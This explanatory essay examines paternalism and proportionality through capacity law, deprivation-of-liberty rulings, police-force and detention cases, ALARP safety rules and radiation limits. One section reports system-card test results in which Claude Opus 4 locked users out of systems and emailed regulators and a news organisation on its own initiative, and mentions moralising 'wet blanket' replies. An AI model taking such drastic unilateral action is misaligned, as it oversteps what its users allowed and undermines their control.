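The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, limits when others can override an adult's decisions. It presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Anyone who wants to override one has to show that an impairment of the person's mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Capacity depends on the decision, so a person may be unable to manage their investments but able to decide where to live. An unwise decision does not by itself prove a lack of capacity. If a person does lack capacity, others must act in their best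 interests, which includes considering their wishes, feelings and values, and whether something less restrictive would do.

The weak point is the assessment of capacity, because professionals responsible for an old woman's safety may think she ought to be in a care home, and then treat her disagreement as a sign that she can't weigh the risks. For example, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Re KK; CC v KK* (2012), the authorities moved a woman to a care home against her wishes, and all the expert witnesses thought she lacked the capacity to decide where to live. The judge, Jonathan Baker, listened to her own evidence and disagreed.

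Baker warned that professionals, "including judges", may confuse whether someone can decide for herself with what would be best for her. They may then conclude that she ought to care more about the physical security of a care home and less about the emotional security of her own home. Baker called this danger the "protection imperative", a phrase from an earlier judgment by Ernest Ryder. 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* reproduces the passage.

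Even when someone is found to lack the capacity to decide for herself, her protector has to consider her happiness as well as her safety. In 2007 James Munby ruled in the case of a woman with schizophrenia and a learning disability, whose local authority wanted to restrict her contact with her long-term partner. He asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?"

### A gilded cage

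When carers confine someone who lacks mental capacity, an outsider has to check that the confinement is justified. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a legal procedure for every "deprivation of liberty" and a right to challenge it in court. Whether a confined person gets these safeguards therefore depends on how the law defines that term.

Under the "acid test" that the UK Supreme Court adopted in the *Cheshire West* case of 2014, people who lacked capacity to decide on their living arrangements were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. One of the judges, Brenda Hale, wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage", meaning that it made no difference whether the people were content or the place was pleasant.

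Requests to authorise confinement in English hospitals and care homes rose from about 14,000 in the year before the ruling to more than 330,000 in 2023–24. Local authorities could not keep up, and many people waited far past the legal deadline for a check that was supposed to protect them.

In June 2026 the court overruled *Cheshire West*. In the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven justices held unanimously that the acid test had departed from the European court's case law. Judges must instead consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions. The court also found the following relevant:

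- whether the person complies or objects
- how normal the setting is, such as the person's own home
- whether the person's own illness, and not an outside restriction, keeps them where they are
- what the restrictions are for

The court also held that someone who lacks legal capacity may still be able to give "valid consent" to confinement. The person must be aware enough of their living arrangements to know whether they are happy with them, and must be able to communicate this. Nobody may infer consent if there is serious doubt.

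Suppose a public authority arranges care for the elderly woman, who now has dementia and can't decide where to live. An assistant watches her constantly and keeps the front door locked. Under the acid test, this was a deprivation of liberty even if she never tried to leave. Under the new approach, it probably isn't one if she is at home and plainly content, but it may well be if she keeps trying to get out.

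Giving weight to her wishes is clearly better than treating them as legally irrelevant, but contentment is hard to judge from outside. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns that people may not object because they are sedated, fear the consequences or don't want to be a burden. It tells staff to ask "how do we know what this individual actually understands and wants?" The court also acknowledged, in a passage reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, that sedation, physical restraint and electronic monitoring could be "overused, misused or abused", even in a person's own home.

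Purpose is the most doubtful factor. Almost everyone who restricts a vulnerable person says they do it for protection, and many believe it, so a good purpose does little to distinguish necessary restrictions from excessive ones. The court limited this problem by treating purpose as relevant but not decisive.

The guidance predicts far fewer authorisations in the long term, which would mean fewer outside checks. The National Autistic Society, Mencap and Mind, three charities that took part in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports. According to 39 Essex Chambers, they can't appeal it to the European court because it did not decide the rights of any particular person. Whether the charities are right will depend largely on how well local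 authorities notice people who object quietly. Dropping the checks on people who really are content will give authorities more time for those who are not.

### AI systems that lock people out

AI systems have already restricted their users in tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report by the AI company Anthropic on the model's behaviour before release, describes simulated workplaces in which users were doing something seriously wrong. The model was given access to a command line and told something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". It frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of computer systems and emailing journalists and the police.

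In one simulation, the model worked for a drug company and found evidence that executives planned to hide from regulators 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. A user had asked it a loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed its findings to the US Food and Drug Administration and other agencies, and copied in a news organisation.

The model restricted or exposed some people to protect others, so this isn't paternalism, and Mill would not have objected to the aim. The problem is that the model decided on its own that there was wrongdoing, based on whatever documents it happened to see. Anthropic thought such intervention might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong when the information was incomplete or misleading, and advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action. A classifier also found surprising, high-impact actions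 that nobody had directly prompted. These appeared in 58 of 414 test transcripts for Opus 4, compared with 45 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Later models seem to do less of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes about 3,200 simulated sessions. Opus 5 scored no higher than three other recent Claude models on exposing wrongdoing without being asked and on contacting outsiders without permission. No measure of what the model does on its own initiative separately covers locking users out, and another Claude model did the scoring. The scores are also averages over deliberately difficult scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

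The models also show a milder kind of paternalism in how they talk to people. Opus 5 scored better than the other three on supporting users' independent decisions, but was slightly more condescending. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or moralise, than its predecessor. A lecture is much less serious than a lock-out because the user can ignore it, though it may put some people off asking for help.

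### Children, crises and chatbots

Chat companies have a stronger case for restricting users who are children, since Mill's principle covers only adults. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced software that uses account details and patterns of use to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. If the user appears to be under 18, or their age is unclear, ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults misclassified as under 18 can regain full access by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

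Suppose a million people use a chatbot and a tenth of them are children. If the software flags 90 per cent of the children and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults, it restricts 90,000 children and 45,000 adults, and misses 10,000 children. A third of the people it restricts are adults. The company can defend this if the restrictions are mild and adults can lift them easily. The defence is weaker for adults who don't want to send a photograph of their face to read something they are legally free to read.

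OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in alert for adults in a crisis. A user can name one adult as their contact, who must accept the role. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out first. A trained person reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to do this within an hour. If notified, the contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and receives no transcript.

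The case for the feature is that a friend or relative may be able to help when a chatbot can't, and that people often hide a crisis from those closest to them. But strangers review intensely private conversations, and someone who expects an alert may stop talking openly. OpenAI admits that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through. A false alarm can embarrass the user or damage a relationship.

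An alert the user agreed to in advance is not paternalism under Dworkin's conditions. It also differs from the home assistant's reports to the woman's daughter and doctor, which are sent without asking her, because the user chooses who receives it and a person checks each alert. Alerts to parents of teenagers, which OpenAI introduced earlier, don't need the same justification, since parents already make many decisions for their children.

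OpenAI lets users remove their trusted contact at any time, so someone who no longer wants help in a crisis can turn off the protection when it might matter most. The company could prevent this by making the choice of contact binding for a few days. That would protect more people, but it would also hold users to that choice if they changed their mind, whether because of illness or clear thinking.

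## Necessity, proportionality and the least restrictive means

Courts in many countries use much the same procedure to decide whether a protective measure goes too far. It consists of four questions, which a judge takes in order:

1. Legitimate aim: is the purpose important enough to justify restricting anyone?
2. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve that purpose?
3. Necessity: would a less restrictive measure achieve it equally well?
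4. Proportionality in the narrow sense: is the benefit worth the harm?

The procedure grew out of limits that Prussian courts placed on the police in the nineteenth century. The jurist Fritz Fleiner later summed them up: the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court began applying the same limits to legislation in the 1950s, and the Supreme Court of Canada adopted its own version in *R v Oakes* (1986). Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* sets out the Canadian version. American judges separately developed "strict scrutiny", which they use for laws that, for example, classify people by race or restrict speech because of its content.

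| | Canada (*Oakes*) | Germany | United States (strict scrutiny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Pressing and substantial | Legitimate | Compelling |
| Suitability | Rational connection to the aim | Helps to achieve the aim | Narrow tailoring to the aim |
| Necessity | Impairs the right as little as possible | No milder measure works equally well | Often, no less restrictive means |
| Balance | Effects in proportion to the aim | Burden in proportion to the benefit | No separate step |

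### Four laws that failed

A measure can satisfy one question of the test and fail the next. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a law against Sunday trading at the first question. The law's purpose was to make people observe the Christian Sabbath, and a government can't justify restricting a religious freedom by saying that it wants to restrict it.

Police in Ontario found David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil, and the law presumed that anyone with illegal drugs meant to sell them unless they proved otherwise. The judges accepted that fighting the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting a right. But as Beaudoin (2023) explains in *Oakes Case (R v. Oakes)*, the law failed because the judges found no rational connection between possession and trafficking, since someone with a very small amount may well intend to use it.

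Pictures from sexual cable channels sometimes leaked into non-subscribers' homes, so Congress made cable operators block the signal completely or broadcast only late at night, when few children would be watching. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck this measure down five to four, even though it helped, because parents could ask the operator to block a channel in their own home. The dissenters objected that this would do nothing for children whose parents never asked.

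After September 2001, police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia searched records on about five million people for young Muslim men who might be hidden terrorists. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted in 2006 that such a search could help and that no milder measure would be as effective. It still ruled the search unconstitutional, because a general fear of attacks was too weak a reason to examine so many people who had done nothing suspicious. The police would have needed evidence of a specific danger.

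Judges don't always apply the necessity test strictly. According to Simon Fraser University's summary, the Canadian court loosened it within months of *Oakes*, in another case about Sunday trading, and began to allow legislatures a reasonable margin. A court that insisted on the mildest possible measure could reject almost any law, since a lawyer can usually think of a slightly milder alternative.

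### Choosing how to defend yourself

Philosophers apply similar tests to a person who uses force against an attacker. The proportionality test compares using force with doing nothing, and the necessity test compares it with all the defender's other options, so force can be proportionate but unnecessary.

In a 2012 article on necessity in self-defence and war, Seth Lazar argued that defenders usually choose between different risks, rather than between measures that work and measures that fail. He considers an option necessary only if, on the defender's evidence, its extra protection over each less harmful option justifies the extra harm it risks. He also weights the harm morally, so an injury to a culpable attacker counts for less than the same injury to an innocent person.

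Suppose a man with a knife attacks an armed guard in a corridor. The guard can do nothing, step back through a door and lock it, use a stun gun, or shoot. The percentages are chances of death.

| Option | Guard | Attacker | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Lock the door | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Use the stun gun | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Shoot | 1% | 50% | 2% |

If a risk to the attacker counts a quarter as much as a risk to anyone else, shooting does 14.5 points of harm (a quarter of the attacker's 50, plus 2 for the bystander). It makes the guard 39 points safer than doing nothing, so it is proportionate. But shooting makes the guard only 2 points safer than the stun gun does and adds 14.25 points of harm, so it is unnecessary. The stun gun makes the guard 1 point safer than the locked door does, for 0.25 points of weighted harm, so the guard may use it.

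Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) explains why the attacker's risk counts for less. McMahan holds that people who are morally responsible for an unjust threat make themselves liable to defensive force, meaning proportionate force doesn't wrong them. They are not liable to force the defender doesn't need. Bystanders have done nothing to make themselves liable, so McMahan treats harm to them separately, under what he calls wide proportionality. Many philosophers would count the 2 per cent risk to the bystander more heavily than a risk to the guard, because they think killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one.

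McMahan also thinks that a defender should accept more risk for the sake of an attacker who is less responsible. If the man with the knife is a confused hospital patient who can't be blamed at all, his 1 per cent risk from the stun gun counts in full. That risk cancels the guard's gain, so the stun gun is no better than the door.

### When police shoot

In October 1974 a Memphis police officer shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old suspected of burglary, as he climbed a fence to escape. The officer was fairly sure that Garner was unarmed. Tennessee law let police use "all the necessary means" to arrest a fleeing suspect, and shooting may have been the only way to stop him. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if they have good reason to believe that the suspect threatens death or serious injury. The ruling added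 a proportionality limit to a law that had required only that force be necessary.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), an officer became suspicious when a diabetic man hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. The officer stopped the car the man was in, other officers handcuffed him, and his foot was broken during the encounter. The Court held that judges must assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and consider the seriousness of the crime, the threat and any resistance. Lower courts have generally not required officers to choose the least harmful option. American police law therefore has a weaker necessity requirement than Lazar's account, under which the guard had to use the stun gun rather than the pistol.

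A court's ruling on police use of force can depend on how much of the encounter it considers. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots. Barnes died. The lower courts looked only at those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach, because earlier events may show that a person's behaviour is more or less threatening than it looks in the moment. The Court did not decide whether creating the danger, for instance by jumping onto the car, counts against an officer.

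Barnes's mother still lost under the wider view. During the first appeal, Judge Patrick Higginbotham had written that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if the rules had let him consider everything. In September 2025 they did, and he wrote the opinion finding it reasonable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test* (2025). The court stressed that Barnes had ignored commands and tried to drive away on a busy freeway, which put Felix and the public at immediate risk, according to 600 Camp's *Qualified Immunity, On Remand* (2025). The National Police Association (2026), which had supported Felix in court, reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear a second appeal in April 2026. An experienced judge reached opposite conclusions on the same facts, so the instruction to consider everything evidently does little to determine the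 outcome.

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with the question that *Barnes* left open. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three IRA members who they believed were about to detonate a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and had no detonator. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995) the court accepted that the soldiers honestly thought they had to shoot, but it ruled against Britain by ten votes to nine, partly because the authorities could have stopped the three at the border instead of letting them in. At least under European law, a protector who passes up an early, mild measure can't rely on the resulting emergency to justify using force.

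Force can also stop being necessary in the middle of an encounter. In April 2020 a Los Angeles officer, Toni McBride, fired six shots in six seconds at Daniel Hernandez, who was walking toward her with a blade and ignoring her orders to drop it. Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court says ex-LAPD officer may be sued for excessive force* (2026) reports that federal judges considered the first four shots justified. An appeals court held, by six votes to five, that a jury could find the last two excessive, because Hernandez had fallen and McBride had paused for a second and could have reassessed the danger. As the city's lawyers argued, a second is very little time for a frightened person, but it would be easier for a computer program to check again before each step.

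### Detention without trial

In December 2001 Parliament let the British home secretary detain foreigners without charge if he reasonably suspected them of terrorism but couldn't deport them, usually because they might face torture at home. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids such detention, so Britain suspended part of the right to liberty. The convention permits this in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Nine detainees challenged the law, and in *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, tested whether the law met these conditions.

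All the judges except Lord Hoffmann accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, had misgivings, since none of the other 44 countries in the Council of Europe had found it necessary to suspend the right to liberty. But he thought that predicting what terrorists might do was a political judgment that deserved great weight.

The law failed on suitability and necessity. It did nothing about British suspects, although an official review had heard that nearly half of the people of interest to the authorities were British. It also let the detainees leave for any country that would take them. One went to France, where the authorities released him almost immediately, which would have made little sense if he were as dangerous as the government claimed. Another was out on bail, on condition that he stay at home, wear an electronic tag, phone a security company five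 times a day and see only approved visitors. Bingham found it hard to see why such conditions wouldn't stop other suspects too. Baroness Hale reasoned that if the government could contain the threat from British suspects without locking them up, it could do the same with foreigners.

Lord Walker, the only dissenter, thought the law was proportionate. Britain had used it on only 17 people in nearly three years, a special commission reviewed each case, and the foreign detainees were in "a prison with three walls", because they could leave the country. He thought it would be more oppressive to lock up British suspects, who had no right to go elsewhere. He was right about that, but the majority's point was that the government had managed without locking up the British suspects.

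The judges quashed the order suspending the right to liberty, but they could not strike down an act of Parliament or free anyone. *Judges' verdict on terror laws provokes constitutional crisis* (Dyer, White and Travis, 2004) described the anti-terrorist laws as "in tatters". The following March, Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which imposed curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors. Ministers could use these orders on British citizens too. A government that loses because its measure covers too few people can respond by restricting more people, though in this case the restrictions were less severe.

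Critics of the four-part test argue that judges abandon it once a government mentions security. The worst American example is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court promised "the most rigid scrutiny" of racial restrictions and then upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Posner and Vermeule doubt that emergencies permanently reduce liberty, and they think judges should defer to officials during emergencies because officials know more and can act faster. In the detention case, the attorney general argued that judges should leave both the assessment of the threat and the response to ministers and Parliament.

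Bingham answered that judges are poorly placed to predict attacks but can ask whether a response makes sense on the government's own account of the threat. The attorney general chose not to show him and his colleagues the secret evidence, but they didn't need it to notice that the government treated similar suspects differently. But if the government had detained British and foreign suspects alike and let nobody leave, the judges would have had much less basis for assessing the response.

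### An odd login at three in the morning

Suppose someone logs in to an administrator's account on a company network at three in the morning, from a country where the company has no staff, and begins to copy the customer database. The AI agent that protects the network estimates a 20 per cent chance that an intruder has stolen the account. The agent can respond in four ways.

| Response | Chance that an intruder gets the data | Who bears the burden |
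|---|---|---|
| Alert the administrator on call | 10% | Almost nobody |
| Require a new login with a security key | 1% | One administrator, for a minute |
| Suspend the account | 0.4% | One administrator, until a colleague restores access |
| Lock out all administrators | 0.2% | Everyone who keeps the network running |

The aim is legitimate, and all four responses help. If the company has told the agent to keep the chance of losing the data below 2 per cent in any incident, it is clear which response is necessary. The alert isn't enough but the new login is, so suspending anyone's account is unnecessary.

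If the company has told the agent to make the data as secure as possible, the same question has the opposite answer. The new login leaves a 1 per cent risk and suspension leaves 0.4 per cent, so neither achieves the aim as well as locking everyone out, which leaves 0.2 per cent. Locking everyone out is therefore "necessary", and so is any further measure that would cut the risk to 0.19 per cent. When the aim is maximum security, the necessity question excludes only measures that add nothing or that restrict people more than an equally effective one.

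The question therefore restrains a protector only if the aim includes a set level of protection. In the Playboy case, the majority and the dissenters effectively disagreed about that level, since blocking on request protected many children but not all of them. In the detention case, the government had shown what level it accepted by leaving British suspects free, and Hale held it to the same level for foreigners. A company can be held to its own practice in the same way. If it normally asks for a new login when a salesperson's account shows unusual activity, and considers that safe enough for equally sensitive data, the agent has no good reason to suspend an administrator instead.

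Someone other than the protector has to set the level beforehand. An agent that chose its own level after seeing the options could pick 0.3 per cent and make the lockout necessary again. The level also doesn't determine how much money the company should spend to spare people inconvenience. The company could pay someone to phone administrators overnight when their accounts behave oddly, which would restrict nobody but cost far more than a new login.

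The agent also has to ask the four questions again after each step, as the appeals court thought McBride should have done. Once it has suspended the odd account, that account can do no more harm, so locking out everyone else would require new evidence that the intruder controls other accounts.

### Alexy's weights

If the administrator lost a security key last week, a new login does little to prove who is using the account, and suspension becomes the mildest response that keeps the risk below 2 per cent. The last step is to decide whether the reduction in risk justifies the harm of suspension, since the administrator may be on a business trip and trying to repair a fault that has taken down the company's website.

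The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a formula for such decisions:

W<sub>1,2</sub> = (I<sub>1</sub> × W<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>1</sub>) / (I<sub>2</sub> × W<sub>2</sub> × R<sub>2</sub>)

The top line concerns the interest the measure restricts (here, the administrator's access), and the bottom line concerns the interest it protects (the customers' data). I<sub>1</sub> is how seriously the measure interferes with the first interest, and I<sub>2</sub> is how important it is to protect the second in this case. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> are the general importance of the two interests, on the same scale. R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side, which Alexy grades as certain (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). The measure is disproportionate if the result is above 1 and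 may go ahead if it is below 1.

Suppose the suspension interferes moderately with the administrator's work, which is certain, and protecting the data is a serious matter, but the theft of the account is only plausible. If the two interests are equally important in general, they cancel out:

(2 × 1) / (4 × ½) = 1

This is a tie, which Alexy leaves to the legislature in constitutional cases. The equivalent here would be to ask the company. If the agent finds firm evidence of theft, the result falls to 0.5 and the agent may suspend the account. If the website fault is costing the company so much that the interference counts as serious, the result rises to 2 and the agent may not suspend it.

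Changing one grade is enough to reverse the answer, and critics say that judges invent the grades. Justice Antonin Scalia compared weighing unlike interests to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The result also depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. If light, moderate and serious were 1, 2 and 3, the tie would become 1.33 and the suspension would be disproportionate, even though nobody's view of the facts had changed.

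Alexy replied that people can often agree on rough grades. Hardly anyone would call a health warning on a cigarette packet a serious interference with a tobacco company's business, or call the harm from smoking light. The formula is meant to make judges state their assumptions separately, so that others can challenge them one at a time, and he did not claim that it produces the weights. This is a reasonable defence of the formula as a way to organise an argument, but it gives little reason to trust the result when the numbers are close, so an agent that calculates 0.95 has not shown that it should suspend anyone.

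Another objection is that balancing lets a large enough danger override any right. For this reason, German constitutional law exempts human dignity from balancing. In 2005 Germany passed a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane before terrorists could crash it into a target. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law a year later because killing innocent passengers to save others would treat them as mere objects and so violate their dignity. This flat prohibition doesn't depend on anyone's choice of weights, but it applies even when the passengers would die within minutes anyway and shooting the plane down would save thousands of people on the ground.

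## Tolerable risk and rules for when to stop

A judge deciding whether a milder measure would protect people well enough has to know how much protection is enough. Safety engineers constantly face the same question, because they can nearly always make a mine, factory or railway a little safer. British law gives them a rule for when to stop, which comes from a case about a roof fall in a coal mine.

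A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards as he walked along it. According to the Government of Barbados' *Reasonably Practicable*, the National Coal Board argued that shoring it up would have been too expensive. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to keep such roadways secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal ruled for Edwards's widow. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may skip a precaution only after showing "a gross disproportion between them", so an owner must still take a precaution when the burden only slightly outweighs the risk.

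Most British employers now have a similar duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, also speaks of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE applies the *Edwards* test to both the Act's wording and ALARP.

### Three regions of risk

In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the regulator divided risks into three regions and suggested boundaries for the risk of death.

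| Region | One person's chance of death per year | What the employer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
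| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the law still requires any reasonably practicable measure |

The lowest boundary is far below the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. HSE set a separate limit for large accidents at industrial sites, judging a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 or more people at once to be intolerable. It described all these figures as guidelines.

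HSE admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that 126 workers died in accidents in Great Britain in 2025/26, or 0.37 per 100,000. That is about 1 in 270,000, far below the limit for workers but nearly four times the broadly acceptable level. Risk varies widely between trades, but the average suggests that many workers are in the middle region, where the duty to keep reducing risk matters more than the limit.

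### A price for safety

HSE needs a price for preventing a death so that it can compare a risk with a sum of money. In 2001 it used about £1 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. The price applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people, before anyone knows who would have died, and is not meant as the worth of a particular person.

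HSE then multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which sets how far costs may exceed benefits before they become grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for this factor, but it tells its inspectors that its nuclear specialists start with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

Suppose 1,000 workers each face a 10-in-a-million chance of death every year, and a new ventilation system would cut it to 5 in a million for 20 years. The system would avert 1,000 × 0.000005 × 20 = 0.1 deaths. At an assumed £2 million per death, this is worth £200,000, and applying a factor of 3 sets the employer's required spending limit at £600,000. The employer must buy the system if it costs £500,000 but can refuse if it costs £1 million.

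HSE's current price raises the ceiling to about £679,000, so the employer must still buy the £500,000 system and can still refuse the £1 million one. Changing the factor matters more. With a factor of 2 the employer could refuse both systems, and with a factor of 10 it would have to buy either one. HSE also lets employers discount future safety benefits by 1.5 per cent a year, which lowers the £600,000 ceiling to about £515,000, just enough to keep the £500,000 system compulsory.

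Uncertainty is also a reason to spend more on safety. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the inputs to such a calculation may be wrong by a factor of three or more. If so, an employer who hasn't already assumed the worst can't reject a safety measure just because it costs up to three times the ceiling. The £1 million system costs only 1.7 times the ceiling, so an employer with poor estimates of the risk might have to buy it.

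### Where the rule keeps pushing

Once the ventilation system is in place, the employer has to consider the next improvement. Halving the risk again would avert 0.05 deaths, so the spending ceiling drops to £300,000. It drops to £150,000 for the next halving and £75,000 for the one after that. The employer stops because each further halving saves fewer lives and so justifies less spending. In the hazard-rate and Gordon-Loeb models, protection also stops when the price gets too high.

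ALARP doesn't set a level of risk at which the employer may always stop. If a device that halves the risk costs only £20,000, the employer has to buy it even when the risk is already below one in a million. HSE expects employers to choose the option with the lowest residual risk whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate, and won't accept a slightly less safe one just because it is much cheaper. Nor can an employer refuse a measure because it can't afford it. A safer method that was once optional may become good practice when new technology makes it affordable, and HSE can then require it.

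The rule also limits spending better than it limits control. HSE's checklist counts only the employer's costs and leaves out costs to anyone else, including the public. Cheap cameras that watched visitors all day could easily pass the calculation, because the visitors' loss of privacy wouldn't be counted. HSE does consider lost convenience and choice when it proposes its own regulations, so a comparison of costs and benefits can include such losses. Anyone who applies the ALARP calculation to a protector that restricts people has to add the burden on those people.

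British judges and ministers have begun to question how strict the test is. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about workers with damaged hearing, Lord Mance said that the gross disproportion test "places an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", as the safety magazine SHP reports. HSE's guidance still uses the test. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), commissioned by the government, argues that nuclear companies and regulators have lost sight of the word "reasonably". In its account, companies add complexity to avoid arguments with regulators, consultants profit from that complexity, and safety documents become so long that readers miss the main dangers.

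The taskforce wants the government, rather than individual regulators, to define what risk the country will tolerate. In *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, a press release of March 2026, the UK government promises to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. The proposal moves the decision about when to stop adding precautions from officials who would be blamed for an accident but don't pay for precautions to ministers who want power stations built quickly and may leave office long before an accident.

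### Is any dose of radiation small enough?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar rule for radiation. For about 50 years it has required reactor operators, hospitals and others to keep doses under fixed limits and, beyond that, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The rule is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe, so every reduction would do some good.

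The model is hard to test at low doses. David Brenner, who directs radiological research at Columbia University, told reporters that researchers are looking for a very small increase in cancer when about 40 per cent of Americans develop it anyway (WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026)).

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits. The NRC published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC kept the linear model and concluded that the evidence doesn't support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. It still proposed to drop ALARA, which the Energy Department had already stopped using. The annual limits would stay at 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, and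 operators would have to take more precautions as workers' expected doses approached the limit. A new procedure would allow some workers higher doses in special circumstances. The rule could take effect in early 2027.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit to go as slowly as reasonably achievable, which would leave them unsure whether to drive at 50 or 25. He thinks this uncertainty particularly hampers companies that design new, smaller reactors. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, considers ALARA a fair idea, but says that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter measures because people disagree about what is reasonable.

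Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, answers that ALARA gives companies a reason to maintain the practices that have protected workers and the public. He also warns that other parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses in some cases. The industry's trade association denies that doses would climb to the limits, and the NRC agrees, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slower and more expensive, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

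Nieh's comparison works only if it would be acceptable for everybody to drive at the speed limit. By a common rule of thumb, 100 rem adds about five percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A worker who received the full 5 rem every year would therefore add about 1 in 400 to that chance each year, which is more than twice HSE's limit for workers. The American limits were tolerable largely because ALARA kept people well below them. If companies keep doses that low out of habit after the rule is gone, little will change, but nobody will have a general duty to do so.

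The NRC could also reduce the ambiguity by setting a price for each unit of dose avoided. Its 1975 rules for releases from reactors required equipment that cut the nearby population's dose for less than $1,000 per person-rem, where one person-rem is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten. Under such a rule, operators know when they may stop adding precautions, but they still have to take every one that costs less than the threshold. The figure needs updating from time to time, but that is a much smaller problem than leaving "reasonably" undefined.

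### The price of preventing terrorism

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, applied the methods of safety regulators to American counterterrorism. In a 2010 article, they estimated that from 1970 to 2007 an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 3.5 million, a risk HSE would have called broadly acceptable.

Their book *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) asks how many attacks the extra spending since 2001 would have to prevent to be worth its cost. A security measure pays for itself if

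number of attacks per year × loss per attack × share of the risk removed

is at least as large as the yearly cost. Mueller and Stewart put the increase in domestic security spending at $75 billion a year and assumed that it removed 45 per cent of the risk. For attacks that each cause $100 million of damage, like a successful car bomb in Times Square, the spending breaks even only if there would otherwise be 75 ÷ (0.1 × 0.45) = 1,667 of them a year, or more than four a day.

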